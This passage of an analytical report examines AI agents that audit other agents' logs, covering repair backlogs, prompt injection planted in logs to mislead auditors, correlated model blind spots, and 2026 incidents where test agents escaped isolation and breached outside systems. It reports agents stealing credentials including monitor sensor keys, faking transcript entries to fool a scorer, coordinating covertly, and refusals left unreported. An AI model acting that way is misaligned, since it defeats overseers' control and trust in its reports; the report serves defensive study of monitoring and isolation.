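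Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from May, attributes the low number of patches partly to timing, because most of the 90 days that maintainers customarily have before publication still remained. That no longer explains the missing patches for the oldest reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those flaws, minus any duplicates, still had no known patch more than five months later. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

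Maintainers with too many reports need to know which weaknesses to fix first, and Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. In Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers agreed with Claude's severity rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical. Microsoft's system may set priorities more usefully, because it checks whether another control already prevents an attacker from exploiting the weakness.

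Companies may fix flaws in their own systems faster than volunteers fix them in open-source software. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a company's code, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of the product's public beta. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing code they owned. Removing an unused permission is often even quicker than patching code, but someone first has to confirm that nothing depends on it.

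Delay also wastes effort. Garrity counted 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In a company, an auditor that repeats its checks every night could fill a queue with reports of the same unrepaired weakness, so it should update the existing report instead of opening another.

### Wrong policies and flaws that appear only in use

The policy itself can be wrong. If somebody had copied the maintenance agent's policy from an agent that replaces passwords, the policy would allow access to the credentials file. An auditor that only compared the policy with the permissions would report no difference. An auditor that also checked the log could still question the access, because the log would show that the agent had not used it in 300 runs.

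Software-generated policies need the same scrutiny. If Microsoft's assurance tree omitted a control, the agents that follow the tree might never look for it. Codex Security lets customers correct its threat model and learns from their changes to a finding's severity. This should reduce irrelevant reports, but if an employee wrongly marked a serious flaw as minor, the agent could give similar flaws less emphasis later.

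An agent can cause harm even when its settings are correct. For example, a maintenance agent needs to read tickets, so an auditor has no reason to remove that permission, even though a ticket can contain planted instructions. The auditor also has no reason to remove an approved messaging tool, even though the agent could use it to leak a password.

A weakness can also appear and disappear between two checks. Suppose an intruder gives the maintenance agent a new permission for five minutes and then removes it. An auditor that lists permissions every 15 minutes, at times unrelated to the intrusion, has a one-in-three chance of seeing it. An auditor that checks once a night will almost certainly miss it. The company can catch such changes by logging every permission change and starting an audit whenever one occurs. The auditor could then find the temporary permission in the log even if the intruder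 had already removed it.

### Letting the auditor make repairs

An agent that fixed the flaws it found would shorten the backlog, but most makers keep a person in charge. Every patch from Claude Security needs human approval, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Google leaves approval to developers, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists separate commands for finding, verifying and fixing flaws, so a company can use the agent to verify a flaw and have its own developers write the fix.

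Automatic repair is easiest to justify when a test can show whether it worked. In July 2026 Google connected its CodeMender agent to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for testing open-source programs with large numbers of unusual inputs. Each crash gives CodeMender a specific failure to repair. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how the system then checks in isolation that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the program's functional tests. Google's engineers also review each patch, but only temporarily, during the beta.

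These tests are strong evidence that the patch stops that crash, but weaker evidence that it removes the underlying flaw, which another input might still trigger. The project's maintainers also have to review the patch, and Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken open-source projects more time to review than they were worth. Unless its patches are very good, an agent that writes patches can therefore replace a backlog of flaws to fix with a backlog of patches to review.

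Permissions are harder to repair automatically because a wrong removal may cause no failure for months. The agent.ceo system starts an automatic repair if it has a "safe fix" and its confidence in the finding exceeds 0.95. The company reports that the agent made 14 high-severity findings on its first night, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them. If the system repaired 14 findings, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistaken repair would be about 51%. High confidence that a permission is unused also doesn't mean that removing it is safe. The auditor could be 99% sure that the maintenance agent has never used a permission and still break the year-end report by removing it.

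A company could limit automatic repairs to changes that remove access and are reversible within minutes, but it would still need exceptions. For example, if the auditor removed a seemingly excessive permission from the program that collects the logs, the company would lose the records it needs to notice the mistake. An auditor that makes repairs also needs permission to change the system, so a planted instruction that misled it could do much more damage than one that misled a read-only auditor.

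## Whether the auditor agent can be relied on

Even a read-only auditor can do harm, because people may stop looking at a run once the auditor has cleared it. The plans therefore depend on a fifth premise, that the auditor reports reliably. The table shows four ways it could fail on the night run.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor is mistaken | It takes the access to the credentials file for part of the test setup | Evidence for every verdict; planted test cases |
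| Text in the log misleads it | Another line in ticket 4127 tells any reviewer to report no problem, and the auditor obeys | Marking log text as untrusted; few privileges |
| It shares the agent's blind spots | It runs on the same model and accepts the same bad excuse | A fresh conversation; a different model |
| It misreports | It claims to have read the ticket's edit history but never opened it | A comparison of the report with the auditor's own log |

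### Mistakes and the evidence for a verdict

An auditor agent can make mistakes even when no one is attacking it. Five of the misses in the Purdue experiment were errors of judgement, which more detailed logs might not have prevented. Wang and colleagues point out that a detailed log isn't necessarily sufficient evidence, and that any claim based on it needs supporting records, a standard of comparison and some form of validation.

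A company can require the auditor to cite the records behind each verdict, including a verdict that nothing is wrong. To clear the night run, for example, the auditor would have to cite the line of test code that connects to the database, and network records of other programs using the same address. Ordinary code can confirm that these records exist and contain the quoted text, but not that they justify the verdict, so somebody still has to check some of the reasoning. Requiring citations also makes every audit more expensive, including the thousands that clear a harmless run.

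Repeating an audit reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which describes a log-search tool called Sieve, suggests running the tool several times and comparing the results. If an auditor misjudges a case at random in 10% of attempts, the majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if it misunderstands the case in the same way each time, all three attempts will be wrong.

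### Why logs are untrusted input

Outsiders write much of the text in a company's logs. The trace of the night run includes ticket 4127, and other traces include web pages, emails and messages from other agents. The monitored agent also writes some of the text, including its stated reasons, which may be misleading. An auditor based on a language model reads all of this text alongside its own instructions, so an attacker can use prompt injection against it without breaking into the log. Hash chains and signatures don't prevent this, because the log accurately records the line planted in the ticket.

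The security company Tenable found a prompt injection vulnerability in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that can summarize a customer's logs (*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, 2025). A stranger could include instructions in a request to the customer's website, and the server would log them. If the customer later asked about the logs, the assistant could follow the instructions and show a link to a fraudulent page. Tenable warned that an attacker might also exploit the assistant's connections to other services. Google fixed the problem by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries. This makes phishing harder, but it doesn't stop planted text from influencing what a summary says.

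In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text misleads an AI analyst. They gave GPT-4o-mini artificial logs of ordinary network attacks and added four types of planted text to the malicious entries. The table shows the planted text's average success rate across the four types.

| Analyst's task | No defence | Log text marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspected instructions removed | Marked, and only fixed answers allowed |
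|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 21% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Summarize the incident | 38% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The averages combine very different results for different types of attack. Blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority made the undefended analyst label 68% of the malicious entries as benign, and still succeeded in 15% to 33% of cases with defences in place. Text that imitated the structure of the log spoiled 96% of undefended summaries. The analyst usually left the attack out or played it down, but hardly ever called it benign. A company that checked only the labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

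GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the test didn't cover agents that can look things up, so the rates may be quite different for a current auditor. The experiment is better evidence that simple defences reduce the problem but don't remove it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing which field each piece of text came from, and letting the model recommend inaction only when there is explicit evidence that software can check.

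### Limiting what a misled auditor can do

Some planted text will probably get through, so the auditor should have few privileges. An auditor that can read logs but not change anything may still give a wrong verdict, but it can't delete the evidence. It should also have its own account and keys. If it shared the maintenance agent's account, an intruder who controlled that account could interfere with the audit, and it would be harder to tell from the log which agent did what.

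An auditor with read-only access can still leak what it reads if it can contact outside addresses. Sieve runs code written by a language model over the logs but blocks that code from the outside network, so the code can leak information only through the output that the analyst sees. That output needs the same protection as the log, because if the auditor quoted the 02:11:50 record in full, its report would contain the company's passwords.

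These restrictions make the auditor less useful. It would need an approved lookup service to find out who owns the outside address, and a separate copy of the system to check whether the tests pass without the password. It also couldn't remove the maintenance agent's access after finding a leak, so a person or another program would have to do that, which takes time.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

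An argument that convinced the maintenance agent may well convince an auditor that runs on the same model. The risk is greater if the model judges its own action in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

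In one coding test, a model's ratings separated correct from incorrect repairs almost perfectly in a new conversation, with an AUC of 0.99. When the model wrote and rated a repair in the same response, the AUC fell to 0.89. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that had followed planted instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The remedy is to give the auditor the trace in a new conversation, though this uses more compute because the model has to process the text again.

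A new conversation doesn't remove blind spots that come from the model's training, so a company might also choose an auditor from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, reporting that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. But it also reports stronger correlation between accurate models, which are the ones a company would want as auditors.

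More recent results are less encouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard approximation converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

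effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three models from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The six leading models shared far fewer errors with five smaller models whose weights are public than with each other. Adding the smaller models to the six raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%. A weaker auditor may notice something that stronger ones miss, but it also makes more mistakes, so its disagreement is a better reason to recheck their verdict than to overturn it.

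These tests compared answers rather than agent traces, so the figures may not apply to auditors. Still, the pattern isn't limited to one kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an automated judge of another type. Using a second model also means that the company must either send its sensitive logs to another provider or run the model itself.

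### Refused audits and incomplete reports

An auditor may fail to give a verdict because its model's provider refuses the request. In the Purdue study, Anthropic's safety filters refused 15 of the 347 requests to the auditor's model. Zhang and colleagues counted these refusals as flags, although one of the 15 affected runs was safe. The detection rate of 72.8% could have been as low as 55.6% if the auditor had missed the harm in all 14 unsafe runs. It might have detected some of that harm later if the refusals had not stopped the audits.

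An auditor that refuses to assess a run is reacting to the text it was given, so its refusal doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. In one case, the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and the provider accepted the request once that word was removed. Counting refusals as flags worked well in a test where more than half of the runs were unsafe, but in a company whose agents routinely analyse harmless copies of attack code, most refusals would probably be false alarms. Ignoring refusals would still be worse, because the auditor could not then report some of the most dangerous runs.

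The problem also arises outside experiments. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it first sent the attacker's commands to leading models over the internet, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This also kept the stolen credentials in those records inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. This preparation requires suitable hardware and staff time even if no incident occurs.

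A refusal does more damage if the auditor's report omits it. According to a news summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of a task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. If an auditor agent did this, readers of its report could mistake the part it skipped for one where it found no problem.

An auditor should therefore keep its own log, stored where the auditor can't alter it. A program can compare this log with the report and check that each assigned trace has a verdict, a refusal or a note of insufficient evidence. It can also catch the auditor falsely claiming to have opened the ticket's edit history. But if the auditor opened the history and left out the planted line it found, the log would show that the auditor did the check. Somebody would have to repeat part of the audit to discover the omission. The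 company also has one more log to store and protect.

### Measuring reliability with planted cases

Usually nobody knows how many harmful runs an auditor has missed. A company can estimate this by planting harmful cases whose answers it knows. Suppose it adds 50 staged leaks to the logs and the auditor finds 45. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but 50 cases leave considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range:

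[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.9, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. If the auditor found 450 of 500 staged leaks, the range would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

The interval accounts only for chance in a random sample. Staged leaks aren't a random sample of real harm, because somebody had to think of them. Suppose that, of the 50 staged leaks, the auditor found all 40 sent to unfamiliar addresses but only five of the ten sent through an approved messaging tool. If half of the real leaks used the messaging tool, the detection rate would be 75%, and if all of them did, it would be 50%. Staging more leaks to unfamiliar addresses would not reveal this. Unplanned harm may also take a form that nobody included in the test, and the test gives no detection rate for such harm. People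 and agents that know how a detector works can also adapt to it, so the measured rate may not last.

Khullar and colleagues found that monitors could seem more accurate when tested on fixed examples than when judging actions they had just taken. When a model rated code in the same response that supposedly produced it, the AUC fell only if the model had actually written the code. A company should therefore present planted cases to the auditor in the same way as real ones.

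Planted cases also take work. The staged leaks need dummy passwords, and somebody has to keep the leaks out of any anomaly detector's baseline and stop the response team from treating them as real. Once the company has used a case to improve the auditor, it needs a new one for the next test. Anthropic has tested its assessments of Claude's behaviour with models that it deliberately made to misbehave, but acknowledges that it did so less extensively than it had intended.

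### Human reviewers and outside evaluators

Random review by people can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, but it's a slow way to find rare misses. Suppose the auditor has cleared 100,000 runs, ten of which were harmful, and people reread 300 at random. At 30 minutes each, this takes 150 hours and has only about a 3% chance of finding a harmful run. If they find none, they still can't rule out nearly 1,000 harmful runs. Reviewers would find more by concentrating on runs that involved passwords or outside addresses, though they should also read a few ordinary ones.

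Employees may share their company's assumptions, which is one reason to involve outsiders. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it suspected that there might be more undetected problem behaviour. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) disagreed more strongly with Anthropic, finding that the company's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey it cited provided little evidence. Neither review tested a log auditor, but both show that outsiders with good access can challenge a developer's reasoning.

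Anthropic has also had Claude review its own risk reporting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model took 24 minutes, pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the section it reviewed largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This is a good sign that a model can criticize its maker, but one published review is little evidence of how often it would.

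Outside review is difficult mainly because evaluators need to see logs that may contain trade secrets and personal data, and the company they examine usually decides what they see. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its account of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a policy proposal by December 15, 2026 on who should fund such evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

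### What an empty result shows

Anthropic has published one result from using AI to examine the company's training records. It checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for egregious conflicts with Claude's constitution, limited to those Claude could detect. The check found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on another sample flagged nothing.

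The value of an empty result depends on the chance that the check would have found a problem if there had been one. Let q be the probability of a problem before the check and d the check's detection rate. If the check never raises false alarms, then:

P(problem | nothing found) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q]

If the probability of a problem is 20% before a check that detects 90% of problems, an empty result lowers it to about 2%. If the check detects only 30%, the probability falls to about 15%. A representative sample can also miss rare problems. If one document in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of containing any harmful document, no matter how good the model reading it was.

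The AI check's agreement with existing reviews is reassuring only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If both overlook the same kind of conflict, their results will agree even though the conflict exists. Anthropic's reviews have missed other kinds of problems in training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos' training to the program that scored the model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. In its review of Anthropic's risk reporting, Claude pointed out that a mechanism for excluding certain data from training had failed repeatedly.

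Neither problem shows that the retired check was faulty, because it looked for conflicts with the constitution, not for errors in the training software. But its empty result did not mean that nothing was wrong with the training. A list of alerts can also be empty because nobody was monitoring the agents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

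Anthropic's decision to drop the routine check was reasonable if the check took a lot of resources and only duplicated other reviews. The check is still worth repeating occasionally, especially after a change in the training data or the model used to read it. The result would be more informative if Anthropic also planted some conflicting documents in the sample and published how many the check found.

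## How unauthorized agent actions were discovered in 2026

The sixth premise is that a finding comes early enough for someone to act on it. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems, and both companies later published accounts of what their staff had noticed and when. Discovery took from 15 minutes to about seven months.

Harmful actions may be discovered late because the log omits them, because nobody examined the log, or because somebody received an alarm and acted on it too late. More complete logging doesn't fix slow responses to alarms.

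In the table, the delay runs from the first unauthorized activity to the day when somebody recognized it.

| Incident | Activity | Discovery | Delay | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months | Staff who were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic: three incidents disclosed on July 30 | From April | July 24 | Up to about three months | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
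| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | Six to eleven weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, as recognized by OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | Nine days | A security alert, then matching credentials |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, as recognized by Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 | About two days at most | Hugging Face itself |
| OpenAI: model in training reaches the internet | September 20 | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Automatic monitors |

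The dates of the Medicare case don't show which of the three causes applied. The other cases are clearer.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other. Instead, they turned Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, into a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier occasions on which people at the company saw agents misuse the server:

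- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
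- On July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that it had an unauthorized user and that the intrusion reached administrator level. They took the server offline the same day, and the tests resumed on July 7.

These warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. On June 27 the responders had the right explanation, so a better detector or auditor agent could have added little. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

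Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated were reason enough to stop the run, even though hindsight makes it easier to distinguish these three warnings from all the alerts that led to nothing.

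The alert that finally led to a response came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, when a security tool detected unusual calls connected with Artifactory's accounts. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security tool. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's current targets of 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for ruling out a false alarm, they would have paused the test by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

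At first nothing linked this alert to Hugging Face, which had announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Identifying the attacker required records from both companies. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

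Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI. According to the blogger Dubach's summary of its timeline, it cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they entered its live systems. By then, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

The two companies' timelines don't quite match. Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running a command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on July 9. In OpenAI's, the agents' first confirmed control of a sandbox at Modal, a hosting company, came at 11:34 that day. If both entries refer to the same machine, OpenAI's timeline leaves out more than seven hours when the agents controlled it.

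### Transcripts that nobody had examined

Anthropic had evidence of its own incidents in its files for months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models took security tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. They got into the systems of three real organizations while looking for the test's fictional targets.

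Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Nearly all of the three-month delay therefore passed before anyone looked. The company notified the affected organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

In one attack, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic didn't discover the attack until its own review much later.

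Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling was unlikely to find the three incidents, which involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

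The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They included a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had missed the attack because it never saw these transcripts, and nothing in the review showed that they were missing.

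A much wider search followed, which Anthropic describes in a later assessment of the four incidents. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is fairly reassuring about attacks over the internet, though less so because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. A filter for internet access is also poorly suited to finding harm that stays inside the company's own network.

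It's unclear whether anyone noticed the activity before July. In a September 2 letter, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic. He also asked whether Anthropic or Irregular had kept network logs of the tests, and who was responsible for reading them.

### Gaps and false entries in the logs

Missing records don't explain most of the delay in either company's main cases. That may be partly because investigators reconstructed all of these cases from records, and an attack that left none would probably not be in the table.

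METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside check on such records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their evidence was a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

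To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' isolated environments restarted. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which are needed to work out how long an alarm took. The investigators estimated these times and checked the estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

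Some transcript entries were false. The agents wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials that were easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different copy of the record from the one the investigators received. If they use the same copy, even a hash chain wouldn't reveal the false entries.

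The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but they couldn't rule it out. By July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, the agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the board.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had, if anything, been too critical, partly because the other agents on the message board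 had approved the change.

This is the problem of shared blind spots in a real investigation. METR thinks a careful person would have avoided most of these errors, but that people couldn't have done the work in the time available.

### Whether existing monitors would have raised an alarm

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The table shows the share of actions each monitor would have flagged, or the share of turns for the cyber filters.

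| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the event, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged; rate not given |
| Same review, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not given | None |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Filters against dangerous cyber requests | More than 40% | More than 40% | More than 40% |

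Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was taking place. What Claude wrote also influenced Anthropic's staff, and was partly why the company described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that its surroundings were simulated, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

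Hiding the reasoning would not solve the problem. The internal research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, and without this statement the monitor did not flag the run. A company could run the review both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version flagged the run. On these results, that would have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise the false alarms of both versions.

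The rates in the last row cover only the models' actions, not the test instructions. They still overstate the filters' performance, because the filters are meant to block any cyber work that could also serve an attacker, and they flagged many turns that came before the models reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use the filters or auto mode in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. All the runs in the table were known to be harmful, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

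Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who responded to an alarm within an hour could have stopped much of it.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI already had a monitor for its internal coding agents before July. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that in five months the monitor examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to review. The monitor raised no highest-severity alerts on real conversations. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, although employees and the monitor may overlook the same things.

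The monitor didn't help in July because OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on coding, and the break-in came from a research test. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitors examine an agent's reasoning, its actions and their order.

On July 20, the same day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a monitor that reviews a long-running model's entire runs. The monitor was not a response to the break-in.

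| Company | Change | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of advanced models in training and tests | In use, with coverage still growing |
| OpenAI | More sensors on individual machines | Deployment under way |
| OpenAI | A tool to stop all tests of a given type | In development |
| OpenAI | Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an urgent alert | In development |
| OpenAI | Rules for which behaviour staff must escalate | In development |
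| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | In use for internal cybersecurity tests and some training |
| Anthropic | Review after the event for most internal use of its most advanced agents | In use |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring by outside companies that test its unreleased models | Requested of those companies |

OpenAI's escalation rules most directly address the mistake of June 27. They will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. Evidence of both was available to the on-call staff that day. The rules will also specify who may pause a test. Automatic shutdown would stop a test when nobody responds, but it would sometimes end a harmless run.

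Anthropic's new classifier can act before a tool call runs, so it can prevent unauthorized actions as well as detect them. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built them in response to the incidents, so this is only weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

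The live monitoring on September 20 worked much faster than anything in July, but one success doesn't establish how often the system will work.

### Isolation first, or detection first

There is a strong case for spending money on isolation and narrow permissions before detection, because they block an agent however fast it acts, and even a quick alarm can come too late. On July 11, Hugging Face's live system disclosed internal data to the agents three minutes after they uploaded the file that caused the leak, so a monitor that notified staff within 30 minutes would not have prevented it.

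Isolation also doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the agent's motives. Mythos 5's reasoning led a monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated, but that reasoning could not have opened a connection blocked by a firewall. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, so a remedy as simple as correct settings might have achieved more than any of the monitors.

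Anthropic and OpenAI had both intended to isolate these agents, but the isolation failed. At Anthropic, internet access remained open for months without anyone knowing, and the company eventually found out by examining what the agents had done. At OpenAI, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6 with tighter restrictions, which blocked several early attempts to get out, but the agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

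On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Some agents need such access even though it makes them dangerous. A company can limit which sites these agents may contact, but someone still has to check what they do on those sites.

Isolation and detection back each other up only if they fail independently. If isolation fails in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 20% of those failures, 0.2% of runs escape without an alarm. If the agents can switch off the monitor after escaping, that figure rises towards 1%. The theft of the sensor credentials on July 19 makes this a practical concern. OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for several overlapping, independent controls, including some that protect the monitoring.

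Good isolation also makes detection easier. An agent with unrestricted internet access may contact thousands of addresses for legitimate reasons, so an examiner learns very little from one more. In an environment that should be offline, any successful outside connection is reason to raise an alarm, and a simple rule on the network logs can find it without a baseline or a language model. Someone would still need the authority to stop the run, and the willingness to do so before knowing exactly what the agents were doing.
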